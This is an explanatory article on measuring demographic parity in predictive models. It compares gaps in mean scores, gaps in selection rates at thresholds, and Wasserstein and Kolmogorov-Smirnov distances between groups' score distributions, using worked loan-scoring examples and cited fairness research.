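# Measuring demographic parity: gaps in means, at thresholds and between whole score distributions

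## Scores, thresholds and three versions of demographic parity

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires a predictive model's output not to depend on a person's membership in a group, such as a race, sex or age band. Researchers and auditors apply it to models used in lending, hiring, insurance and criminal justice. It does not take into account whether the predictions are correct.

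Most models used for approval decisions produce a score first and then a decision, so demographic parity can be defined in three ways. It can require two groups to have the same average score, the same approval rate at a given cutoff, or the same distribution of scores. A model can meet the first two requirements and still fail the third.

### From a score to a decision

A bank, for example, might use a model to decide on loan applications. It fits the model to records of past borrowers' income, credit history and whether they repaid. For each new applicant, the model returns a score, here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The bank then sets a threshold and lends to everyone whose score is at or above it. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whose scores reach the threshold.

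This two-step design has a basis in statistical decision theory, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The rule that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is generally a threshold on the probability of the outcome, and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake determines the threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 3 units and a default costs it 7. Lending to an applicant who repays with probability p then earns 3p − 7(1 − p) on average, so the threshold is p = 0.7, where the bank breaks even. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A change in the bank's costs can therefore move the threshold without changing the model.

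In many settings nobody fixes a threshold in advance. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, point out that decision makers usually work with tools that estimate a continuous quantity, such as success on the job, first-year college grades or risk of default. People then consult the score when they make the final decision. Practitioners often resist tools that return only a yes or no, because these limit their autonomy. A model's developer may never learn which threshold applies, or whether there is one.

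### Describing a group's scores

An example with eight loan applicants shows how the versions of demographic parity can give different results. The four applicants in group A have scores of 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, and the four in group B have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90. Both groups average 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves two applicants from each group, so both selection rates are one half. At a threshold of 0.7, it approves nobody from group A but half of group B.

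The cumulative distribution of a group is the function F(t) that gives the share of the group with scores of at most t. As t increases, F(t) rises from 0 to 1, with a step at each applicant's score. F0 is the function for group A and F1 is the function for group B. F0(0.5) and F1(0.5) are both one half, while F0(0.7) is 1 and F1(0.7) is one half. The selection rate at a threshold t is one minus the share of the group that scores strictly below t, which equals 1 − F(t) when nobody scores exactly t.

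The quantile function uses the same curve to go from a fraction to a score. For a fraction u between 0 and 1, the quantile Q(u) is the smallest score t for which F(t) is at least u. Q(0.75) is 0.55 in group A and 0.80 in group B, meaning that three quarters of group A score 0.55 or lower and three quarters of group B score 0.80 or lower.

For a large population whose scores spread out smoothly, the slope of F at t is the density f(t). The share of the group with scores between a and b is the area under f from a to b. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1. If a group's scores lie evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the density there is 5, because a strip 0.2 wide and 5 high has an area of 1. The scores of four applicants have no density, because F rises in four jumps of one quarter each.

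### The three definitions

Write S for the score and G for the group.

- Mean parity holds when the groups' average scores are equal: E[S | G = A] = E[S | G = B]. The absolute difference between the two averages is the mean gap.
- Threshold parity holds at a stated threshold t when the selection rates are equal: P(S ≥ t | G = A) = P(S ≥ t | G = B). The absolute difference between the two rates is the threshold gap.
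- Distributional parity holds when the groups' scores have the same distribution: F0(t) = F1(t) for every t.

Distributional parity means that score and group are statistically independent, so a person's score gives no information about the person's group. Agarwal and colleagues note that comparing the cumulative distributions at every score is enough to establish whether it holds, because the cumulative distribution of a real-valued score fully determines its distribution.

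The eight applicants' scores satisfy mean parity and threshold parity at 0.5. Listing every possible threshold shows that they do not satisfy distributional parity.

| Threshold | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| above 0.10, up to 0.20 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| above 0.20, up to 0.40 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| above 0.40, up to 0.45 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
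| above 0.45, up to 0.55 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| above 0.55, up to 0.60 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| above 0.60, up to 0.80 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| above 0.80, up to 0.90 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| above 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap disappears only in a narrow band of thresholds around 0.5 and at the extremes, where everybody or nobody gets a loan. Group A has the higher selection rate below that band and group B has the higher rate above it, so a lenient bank and a strict bank could use the same model and favour opposite groups.

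Distributional parity rules out both results, because groups with equal score distributions have equal means and equal selection rates at any threshold applied to everyone. *Classification* warns that selection rates can still differ if the bank sets a separate threshold for each group.

Each version has several names in the literature. Threshold parity is usually called "demographic parity" without qualification, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists statistical parity, equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking as names for it. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) call mean parity "weak" demographic parity in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, and Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) call it a "relaxed version" of the selection-rate measure in *Fairness Through Matching*.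 Both papers call distributional parity the "strong" form, and *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) calls it "threshold invariant demographic parity". "Statistical parity" needs the most care, because Agarwal and colleagues use it for full independence of the score, while most authors mean equal rates of a yes-or-no decision. Readers can be sure which version a work uses only by checking its formula.

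### How the three versions arose

Early work compared selection rates. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) defined a classifier's discrimination as the selection rate of the favoured group minus that of the deprived group. In their example, an employer accepts four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants, a difference of 40 percentage points. They chose the difference because it is the numerator of a standard test for comparing two proportions, and because the test alone can only be used to detect discrimination, not to measure its severity. They acknowledged that similar arguments support using a ratio or a measure from information theory.

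US employment guidelines use the ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule", each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The ratio among the ten applicants is 50%, well below 80%.

In the classic wording of statistical parity, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the people who receive a given classification have the same demographics as the population as a whole. This is equivalent to equal selection rates across groups. A group's share of approved applicants equals its share of all applicants, multiplied by its selection rate and divided by the overall selection rate, so the two shares are equal exactly when the group's selection rate equals the overall rate.

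Selection rates are easy to audit but difficult to use in training. Training usually adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that follow the slope of an objective. A small step moves every score a little, but a selection rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) described this difficulty for the four-fifths rule, which is also a non-convex function of the parameters, so a solver can settle on a solution that is far from the best one.

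Their tractable proxy was the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the classifier switches from no to yes. For two groups, this covariance is π(1 − π) times the difference between the groups' average distances, where π is the share of people in one of the groups. It is zero exactly when the averages are equal, so the proxy is a form of mean parity. It is also convex for the classifiers in question.

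Neither a covariance near zero nor equal selection rates guarantees the other. Zafar and colleagues wrote that a classifier with equal selection rates will have a covariance close to zero in a large enough sample, but this is not always true. For example, if the two upper scores in group A rise from 0.55 and 0.60 to 0.95 each, the selection rate at 0.5 stays at one half, but the group's mean rises from 0.50 to about 0.69.

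The original eight scores show the opposite failure. In logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the covariance is calculated from the log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. The log-odds average to zero in both groups, so a covariance constraint would not change this model, even if the bank then set its lending threshold at 0.7 and turned away all of group A.

Some researchers still use mean-based training targets. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, penalise differences in group mean scores as a tractable substitute for demographic parity. They state that equal means do not imply equal decision rates and that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions, so they evaluate the decisions separately.

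According to *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), most previous work defines the violation of demographic parity as the difference or ratio of the groups' mean outputs. This definition is ambiguous because the mean of a decision coded as 0 or 1 is the selection rate, so the same expression can denote a threshold gap in one work and a mean gap in another.

Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, objected to both practices. Parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at another, and researchers had adopted constraints on the mean largely because constraints on decisions are hard to optimise. They instead required the score itself to be independent of the group, a condition they named strong demographic parity. They measured departures from it by averaging the threshold gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This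 average equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions and is zero only when the distributions are identical.

The aim of full independence is older than the name "strong demographic parity". Agarwal and colleagues traced it to work from 2012 and 2013 that lacked efficient algorithms and statistical guarantees. Their own method, published in the same year as that of Jiang and colleagues, imposed parity at every threshold with an adjustable tolerance. Jiang and colleagues built the condition into the training of logistic regression, and *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) extended such training to tree-based models.

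More recent work also considers parity at some thresholds, rather than at just one or all of them. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026), the user picks a finite set of thresholds and requires parity at each. If the predictions can take only finitely many values and the set includes all of them, this gives full distributional parity. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) enforces parity only for predictions above a given level. For example, a bank that is certain it will never lend below a score of 0.6 has little reason to equalise scores below that level.

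### When the score is itself the outcome

In the loan example, a score affects an applicant only by determining whether they get the loan. At a threshold of 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both get it. If the threshold is fixed and known, the threshold gap measures the difference in treatment directly, and the mean gap is at best a proxy for it.

Equal group means matter in themselves when the model's output is the amount people pay or receive. In their method, Shi and colleagues treat equal means as a surrogate for parity when they classify people by income, but as the parity condition itself when they predict wages by linear regression. Suppose the eight scores were prices in hundreds of dollars. Members of group A would pay between $40 and $60, and members of group B would pay $10, $20, $80 or $90. Mean parity would ensure that the two groups pay the same total, but it wouldn't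 protect the half of group B who pay more than anyone in group A.

Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, analysed motor insurance policies for which the chance of a claim in a given year was 8.67% overall, 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women. If every claim costs the same amount, the premium that covers the expected loss is proportional to this chance. An insurer could then equalise men's and women's average premiums by raising each woman's premium by about 6% and lowering each man's by about 3%. Charpentier and colleagues thought this was perhaps too simple, because it ignores the remaining differences between the two distributions, so they adjusted the whole distribution instead.

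Some scores serve both purposes. A lender may use one score to refuse applicants below a threshold and to set interest rates for the rest. Equal selection rates at that threshold would not guarantee that approved applicants in each group pay similar interest rates.

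## Why equal distributions imply equal means and equal selection rates

Under distributional parity, any rule that uses only the score and chance gives two groups the same distribution of outcomes. One example is a lender that uses one score both to refuse applicants and to set interest rates. Mean parity and threshold parity are weaker, and neither implies the other.

### From equal distributions to equal outcomes

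If two groups of the same size have the same distribution of scores, each member of group A can be paired with a member of group B who has the same score. The two people in a pair add the same amount to their groups' totals and fall on the same side of any threshold, so the groups have equal means and equal selection rates. Kim and colleagues proved a version of this for populations with continuously distributed features. They showed that every model that satisfies distributional parity has a corresponding matching between the groups, though the matched people may have little in common besides their scores.

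The same result follows from the cumulative distributions, whatever the sizes of the groups. The share of a group scoring strictly below a threshold t is the limit of F(u) as u approaches t from below. If F0 and F1 are the same function, these shares are equal, and so are the selection rates.

For the means, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, used an identity that links means to selection rates. A person with a score of 0.6 reaches every threshold up to 0.6 and none above it, which is 60% of the range from 0 to 1. Averaging over everyone in a group gives

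E[S | G] = ∫₀¹ P(S ≥ t | G) dt.

A group's mean score is its selection rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If two groups have equal selection rates at every threshold, their means are equal too.

Equal score distributions also give equal selection rates under decision rules other than a single threshold. A bank might approve everyone who scores 0.7 or more, hold a lottery for those between 0.5 and 0.7, and refuse the rest. Let q(s) be the probability that a rule approves a person with score s. A group's approval rate is the average of q(S) over its members, which depends only on the distribution of their scores. The same is true of a group's average interest rate, or the average of any other amount that the bank calculates from the score. However, the lottery must give people with the same score the same chance in both groups. If it favoured group A, approval rates could differ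 even when the score distributions were equal.

Two groups with equal mean scores can still have different selection rates. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes an example in which each person's score is their probability of acceptance. Everyone in group B has a score of 0.75, while half of group A has 0.5 and the other half has 1. If each person applies once, both groups have an acceptance rate of 75%. If each person applies twice, with independent results, a person with score s has a 1 − (1 − s)² chance of at least one acceptance. The rate rises to 93.75% in group B but only to 87.5% in group A. If the groups had equal score distributions, their rates would be equal for any number of applications, because each person's chance of acceptance would depend only on their score.

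Information theory gives the same result for exact parity. By the data processing inequality, no operation on a variable can increase the information it carries about something else. So if a score carries no information about the group, neither does any decision that depends only on the score. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) points out that the inequality alone does not limit the gap in selection rates when the score carries a little information, and derives a separate bound for that case.

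### Where the guarantee ends

Equal score distributions do not guarantee equal selection rates when the selection rule uses the group as well as the score. For example, if scores in both groups are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.6 for group B gives selection rates of 50% and 40%.

Separate thresholds can also equalise selection rates when the groups' score distributions differ. For the eight loan applicants in the previous section, thresholds of 0.55 for group A and 0.7 for group B would approve half of each group. Alabdulmohsin (2020) proved that, in a broad setting, the most accurate classifier under group fairness constraints applies a separate threshold for each group to the probability of the outcome. It may choose randomly for people exactly at the threshold. Equal approval rates under separate thresholds are therefore not evidence that the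 scores satisfy distributional parity.

Combining the score with other information can also break parity, even if that information is equally common in both groups. Suppose that in each group half the members score 0.4 and half score 0.8, and that half own their homes. In group A the homeowners score 0.8, but in group B they score 0.4. A bank that lends only to homeowners with a score of at least 0.5 approves half of group A and nobody in group B. You can't infer a person's group from the score or home ownership alone, but you can from both together. Parity is guaranteed only if the score and home ownership have the same joint distribution in both groups.

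The extra information may come from another automated system. Dwork and Ilvento considered an advertiser of household goods that always outbids an advertiser of jobs when both bid for the same person. If the household advertiser bids with probability p and the job advertiser with probability p′, the person sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − p)p′. Suppose p′ is 0.5 for everyone, but p is 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men. The job advertiser treats both sexes identically, yet its advertisement reaches 20% of women and 40% of men.

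Human judgement has a similar effect. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) warns that a fairness property of an algorithm's output may not carry over to the decisions unless the decision maker strictly follows the algorithm. It cites research on sentencing in Virginia, where only some judges appeared to take risk assessment scores into account.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) studies a decision maker with mistaken beliefs about the groups. In its simplest model, people differ only in their group, and the algorithm reports one average outcome for everybody. This constant score satisfies distributional parity exactly. But if the decision maker starts out believing that the groups' averages differ by δ, and is equally unsure about both, the report shifts both estimates by the same amount, so the final judgements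 still differ by δ. Reporting a separate average for each group would violate distributional parity but move the believed difference towards the one in the data.

Gillis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment, though they describe the results as preliminary. Participants estimated each person's performance on a maths test from the person's age, gender and education, and from the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants on average predicted higher scores for men, although women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the difference between their estimates for the two groups was indistinguishable from zero.

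### Equal means or equal selection rates alone

A model can satisfy either of the weaker versions while badly violating the other. In an example adapted from Han and colleagues, four people in group A score 0.4 and one scores 0.9, while all five people in group B score 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves one person in group A and everyone in group B, a gap of 0.8 in selection rates.

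The means are equal because differences in selection rate at some thresholds cancel differences at others. Group B's selection rate is 0.8 higher at thresholds above 0.4 and up to 0.5, and group A's is 0.2 higher at thresholds above 0.5 and up to 0.9. The second range is four times as wide, so each difference adds 0.08 to the average selection rate of the group with the higher rate.

The gap in selection rates can be almost as large as 1. If 99 people in group A score 0.495 and one scores 0.995, their mean is still 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 1% of group A and all of group B, where everyone scores 0.5.

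Selection rates can also be equal when the means differ. If group A has scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and group B has scores of 0.45 and 0.95, the bank approves half of each group at a threshold of 0.5, but the means are 0.5 and 0.7. The threshold gap does not depend on how far above the threshold a person scores. If everyone in group A scored 0.5 and everyone in group B scored 1, both selection rates would be 100% and the mean gap would be 0.5, the largest possible with equal selection rates at that threshold.

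Two groups can pass both tests and still have different score distributions, as in the previous section's example of eight applicants. Han and colleagues explain the weakness of the mean in terms of moments, which are the averages of the powers of the score (E[S], E[S²], E[S³] and so on). The mean is only the first moment, and two distributions of scores between 0 and 1 are the same exactly when all their moments agree. Agarwal and colleagues observe that several earlier methods for fair prediction imposed only a few moment constraints, such as zero correlation between the prediction and the group, which for two groups is equivalent to mean parity.

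### Every threshold or a grid of thresholds

Parity at one threshold is a weak condition, but parity at every threshold is equivalent to distributional parity. The proof above shows that distributional parity implies parity at every threshold. To prove the converse, note that as the threshold falls towards t, a group's selection rate approaches the share of the group scoring above t, and one minus that share is F(t). A group's selection rates at all thresholds therefore determine its whole cumulative distribution, so groups with equal rates at every threshold have equal distributions.

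If the groups' selection rates differ at a threshold t, they also differ at thresholds just below t, because lowering the threshold by a small enough amount selects almost nobody new from either group. The average gap across thresholds is then positive, so the average that Jiang and colleagues use can be zero only under distributional parity. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) starts from the same equivalence and relaxes it to define an approximate version of parity.

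An auditor can check only finitely many thresholds, and equal selection rates at those thresholds don't guarantee equal distributions. Suppose the auditor tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and everyone in group A scores 0.41 while everyone in group B scores 0.49. Both groups have a selection rate of 100% at the thresholds up to 0.4 and 0% from 0.5 upwards, so the model passes every test. But at a threshold of 0.45, the bank would approve nobody in group A and everyone in group B.

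If the two groups have equal selection rates at every threshold on the grid, their mean scores differ by less than the spacing between thresholds. This is because rounding every score down to the nearest grid point gives both groups the same distribution and lowers each score by less than that spacing. In this example, the mean gap is 0.08 and the spacing is 0.1. The gap in selection rates at thresholds between grid points has no such limit, and here it reaches 1.

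Rounding the scores also makes a finite grid of thresholds sufficient. Agarwal and colleagues trained their models this way, using 40 evenly spaced thresholds in their experiments. If every score is a multiple of 0.1, a threshold of 0.45 selects the same people as a threshold of 0.5, so thresholds between grid points need no checking. Exact parity on the grid then means distributional parity for the rounded scores. It does not guarantee parity for the original scores, and a bank with access to them could still set a threshold between 0.41 and 0.49.

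### When the versions coincide

If a model outputs only 0 or 1, all three versions are equivalent, because the mean is the selection rate and determines the whole distribution. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, proved that the Wasserstein measure reduces to the ordinary demographic parity gap for such outputs. With a third possible output, the versions can differ. If everyone in group A gets 0.5, while half of group B gets 0 and half gets 1, the means are equal but the distributions are not.

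Equal means also imply equal distributions when the two distributions differ only by a shift. If adding a constant c to every score in group A produces group B's distribution, the mean gap is the absolute value of c, which is zero only when the distributions are identical.

Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, analysed a model of this kind. People's features follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, centred at μ in one group and at −μ in the other. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features and isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. It therefore has a normal distribution with the same variance in both groups and means of m and −m, where m is the weighted sum of the entries of μ. Wegel and colleagues measured the distributional gap with a squared Wasserstein distance and found that it equals m², so it is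 zero exactly when the means are equal. In this model, equal selection rates at any one threshold would also imply equal distributions, because shifting a normal distribution changes its selection rate at every threshold.

Without the assumption of equal spread, two groups can have the same mean and the same selection rate at one threshold but different rates at another. For example, two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 have the same selection rate at a threshold of 0, but at a threshold of 2 their rates are about 2% and 16%.

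A more general condition is that one group's selection rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold. Differences at different thresholds then cannot cancel out, so the mean gap equals the average threshold gap and is zero only if the distributions are the same. The condition holds if the two cumulative distribution curves never cross, which an analyst can check by plotting them.

### A threshold whose gap equals the mean gap

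Even when the curves do cross, the mean gap has a connection to the threshold gaps. Han and colleagues proved that the mean gap is never larger than the average threshold gap, and that at some threshold the gap is exactly equal to the mean gap. The argument has four steps:

1. The mean gap is the absolute value of the average difference between the groups' selection rates. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so it is at most the average of the absolute differences.
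2. At a threshold of 0, everyone in both groups qualifies and the threshold gap is zero.
3. The threshold gap cannot be below its own average everywhere. At some threshold t₀ it is at least as large as the average, and therefore at least as large as the mean gap.
4. If the threshold gap changes continuously between 0 and t₀, it must pass through every value in between, including the mean gap.

The theorem's statement omits continuity, but the proof in the appendix relies on it. The condition holds when no single score is shared by a positive fraction of either group. A finite sample never meets it, because selection rates change in jumps as the threshold moves, so the theorem's conclusion can fail. For example, if the scores are 0.45 and 0.55 in group A and 0.45 and 0.95 in group B, the mean gap is 0.2, but the gap in selection rates is either 0 or 0.5 at every threshold.

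In large samples with few ties, the gap in selection rates at some threshold is close to the mean gap, even if no threshold matches it exactly. If two groups of 1,000 people have 2,000 different scores, the selection-rate gap changes by 0.001 each time the threshold passes a score, so at some threshold it comes within 0.001 of the mean gap.

The first three steps do not need continuity, so a mean gap of 0.1 always implies that the selection rates differ by at least 10 percentage points at some threshold, though not necessarily one that a bank would use. A mean gap of zero does not imply similar selection rates at other thresholds, because a threshold of 0 already satisfies the theorem. For example, the group with four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9 has the same mean as the other group, but its selection rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 80 percentage points lower.

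## Wasserstein and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

Distributional parity rarely holds exactly, so comparing models requires a measure of how far each one falls short. For scores between 0 and 1, Wasserstein distance (W1) is the average parity gap over all thresholds, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (KS) is the largest gap at any threshold.

### Moving one group's scores to match the other's

W1 is the smallest average distance scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Suppose the bank had to change the four scores in group A (0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60) to match the four in group B (0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90). A transport plan lists where each score moves, and W1 is the average distance moved under the plan that makes this average smallest.

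The plan with the smallest average move keeps the applicants in order, so the lowest score moves to the lowest target, the second lowest score to the second lowest target, and so on. The moves are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and W1 is their average, 0.275. If the bank instead moved 0.45 to 0.80 and 0.55 to 0.20, each of those two moves would be 0.35 rather than 0.25. Ye and colleagues showed that an order-preserving plan is optimal for any two groups.

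If the groups differ in size, the plan matches fractions of each group instead of whole people. People at the same fraction u of their groups have scores Q0(u) and Q1(u), where Q0 and Q1 are the quantile functions, so

W1 = ∫₀¹ |Q0(u) − Q1(u)| du.

For example, one group might have scores of 0.4 and 0.6 and another 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The quantiles differ by 0.1 for fractions up to two thirds and by 0.3 above that, which gives a W1 of about 0.17.

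W1 has the same units as the score. If the eight applicants' scores were prices in hundreds of dollars, W1 would be $27.50.

### W1 as an average threshold gap

Jiang and colleagues proved that W1 equals the average threshold gap when scores lie between 0 and 1 and every threshold in that range counts equally. The result follows from counting the decisions that change when scores move:

1. If a score moves from x to y, the decision changes only at thresholds between x and y, which make up |x − y| of the range. The cost of a plan is therefore the share of decisions that change, averaged over all thresholds.
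2. Moving the scores turns group A's selection rate into group B's. At each threshold, the share of decisions that change must be at least the threshold gap.
3. In an order-preserving plan, the share is exactly the threshold gap. If one applicant rose past the threshold while another fell below it, the two would have swapped places, so all the changes at a given threshold go in the same direction.

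No plan can move scores by less, on average, than the average threshold gap, and the order-preserving plan moves them by exactly that much. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, the plan for the eight applicants changes two of group A's four decisions from refusal to approval, which matches the threshold gap of one half.

In terms of the cumulative distributions,

W1 = ∫₀¹ |F0(t) − F1(t)| dt.

W1 is the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves. Slicing that area horizontally instead of vertically gives the quantile formula. Han and colleagues use the area as a fairness metric under the name "area between cumulative density function curves" (ABCC), so ABCC and W1 are the same quantity.

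The threshold gaps listed in the first section give the same result for the eight applicants. The gap is one quarter over thresholds with a total width of 0.3, one half over a total width of 0.4, and zero elsewhere. The area is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.275.

For scores with a different range, W1 is still the area between the curves, but it is an average only when divided by the length of the range.

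### KS as the largest threshold gap

KS is the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions:

KS = sup |F0(t) − F1(t)| over all t.

To calculate KS, an auditor sorts both groups' scores into one list and compares the curves at each score, because the curves change only there. For the eight applicants, KS is 0.5. The threshold gap is 0.5 at thresholds above 0.20 and up to 0.40, and above 0.60 and up to 0.80.

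The KS distance limits the gap in selection rates at every threshold. If it is 0.05, no single threshold applied to everyone can produce selection rates more than 5 percentage points apart. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) uses the same limit, defining approximate parity as a gap of at most ε at every threshold. The tolerance in Agarwal and colleagues' method limits KS in a similar way.

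The guarantee also covers lotteries, as long as a higher score never lowers a person's chance of approval. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.7 and a random half of those between 0.5 and 0.7. Each applicant has the same chance as if the bank tossed a coin to choose between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The gaps in approval rates at those thresholds are 0 and one half, so the lottery's gap is their average, one quarter. The guarantee holds because an average of threshold gaps cannot exceed the largest of them.

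### How the mean gap, W1 and KS compare

For scores between 0 and 1,

mean gap ≤ W1 ≤ KS.

The previous section showed that the mean gap cannot exceed the average threshold gap, which is W1. W1 cannot exceed KS, because an average is never larger than the maximum. For the eight applicants, the mean gap is 0, W1 is 0.275 and KS is 0.5.

W1 differs from the mean gap only when the cumulative curves cross. Let P be the area between the curves at thresholds where group A has the higher selection rate, and N the area where group B does. W1 is P + N and the mean gap is |P − N|, so W1 exceeds the mean gap by twice the smaller area, which is zero if the curves never cross. For the eight applicants, both areas are 0.1375, so W1 is 0.275 and the mean gap is zero.

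If one group has the higher selection rate at every threshold, an auditor who already knows the mean gap learns nothing further from W1. KS can still add information, because it depends on how the area between the two groups' selection-rate curves is spread over the thresholds.

Ye and colleagues give a tighter version of the second inequality, in which W1 is at most KS multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the two groups combined. The eight scores run from 0.10 to 0.90, so with a KS of 0.5, W1 is at most 0.4.

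### A small W1 with a large gap at one threshold

Although W1 ≤ KS, a small W1 does not guarantee a small KS. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51. W1 is only 0.02, because each score in group A has to move by 0.02 to match group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves nobody in group A and everyone in group B, so KS is 1. This gap appears only at thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51, so it barely affects the average over all thresholds, but 0.5 is one of the thresholds a bank is most likely to use.

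This can happen only when both groups' scores are tightly concentrated. If at least one group's scores have a density that never exceeds C, then

KS ≤ √(2C · W1).

To prove this, let k be the KS distance, and suppose the two curves are k apart at some threshold t. The curve of the group with the limited density has a slope of at most C. If that curve is the lower one at t, then moving right, the upper curve cannot fall and the lower one needs a distance of at least k/C to catch up. If it is the upper one, then moving left, the lower curve cannot rise and the upper one needs at least the same distance to come down to it. Either way, the region between the curves contains a triangle with height k and base k/C. W1 is therefore at least the triangle's area, k²/(2C), and rearranging gives the bound.

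If group A's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their density is 1, so a W1 of 0.02 limits KS to 0.2. KS reaches this limit if group B's scores are the same, except that everyone who would have scored between 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.4 instead. One fifth of group B moves by 0.1 on average, so W1 is 0.02. At a threshold just above 0.4, the selection rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, a gap of 0.2.

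| Group A | Group B | Mean gap | W1 | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| all at 0.49 | all at 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| all at 0.49 | all at 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| even from 0 to 1 | same, but scores from 0.4 to 0.6 become 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The bound comes from probability theory. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) applies it to approximations by normal and exponential distributions, which both have bounded densities. According to *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022), KS is often hard to bound directly with the standard techniques, so mathematicians bound W1 first and convert the result.

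A finite list of scores has no density, so Ye and colleagues derived a different bound for finite groups: KS is at most W1 divided by the total width of the threshold intervals where the gap is largest. For the eight applicants, that width is 0.4, so KS is at most 0.275/0.4, or about 0.69. They conclude that the two measures are close, but that depends on the width. In a large sample with thousands of different scores, the gap may reach its maximum only between two neighbouring scores. If those are 0.0001 apart and W1 is 0.02, the bound is 200, which is no help because KS never exceeds 1.

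W1 limits the gap between groups under rules that change gradually with the score, though not the gap at a single threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and an interest rate changes by at most 10 percentage points per unit of score. If W1 is 0.02, the groups' average rates differ by at most 0.2 points. In general, if an outcome changes by at most L per unit of score, the group averages differ by at most L × W1.

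The same argument applies to a gradual lottery. If the chance of approval rises evenly from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at a score of 0.55, people who score 0.49 have a 40% chance and people who score 0.51 have a 60% chance. The gap between them is 20 percentage points, compared with 100 under the single threshold.

W1 is the largest difference between the groups' averages of any function of the score with a slope of at most 1. Rychener and colleagues interpret these functions as possible utilities, meaning the benefit a person gets from a given score. On this reading, KS suits people who care only about passing a threshold, and W1 suits people for whom every small change in the score matters a little.

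Both distances can be small even when the groups' densities differ in many narrow bands. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, compare evenly spread scores with scores whose density follows a sine wave around 1. With ten full waves between 0 and 1, the density varies between 0 and 2, yet W1 is about 0.016 and KS about 0.032. Each band with too many scores is next to one with too few, so the cumulative curves stay close together. No single threshold would produce a large gap in approval rates, but a rule that approved only people in certain bands could.

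### Changing the scale of the scores

KS stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, because the transformation keeps everyone in the same order and each old threshold has a new one that selects the same people. W1 generally changes because it depends on the distances between scores. Doubling every score doubles W1, while converting probabilities to log-odds changes it by a factor that depends on the score distributions.

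A company could therefore reduce W1 without changing how it ranks anyone. Suppose the bank shrinks the score ranges 0.10–0.45 and 0.55–0.90 to a tenth of their width and stretches the rest so that scores still run from 0 to 1. All the threshold gaps lie in the compressed ranges, so W1 falls from 0.275 to 0.0275. KS is still 0.5, and the bank can still choose thresholds that approve the same applicants as before.

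Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity is a defect. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, think it is. They argue that a logistic regression should get the same fairness measure whether it outputs probabilities or log-odds, because later decisions would probably adapt to either. They also warn that someone could transform the scores to hide a gap.

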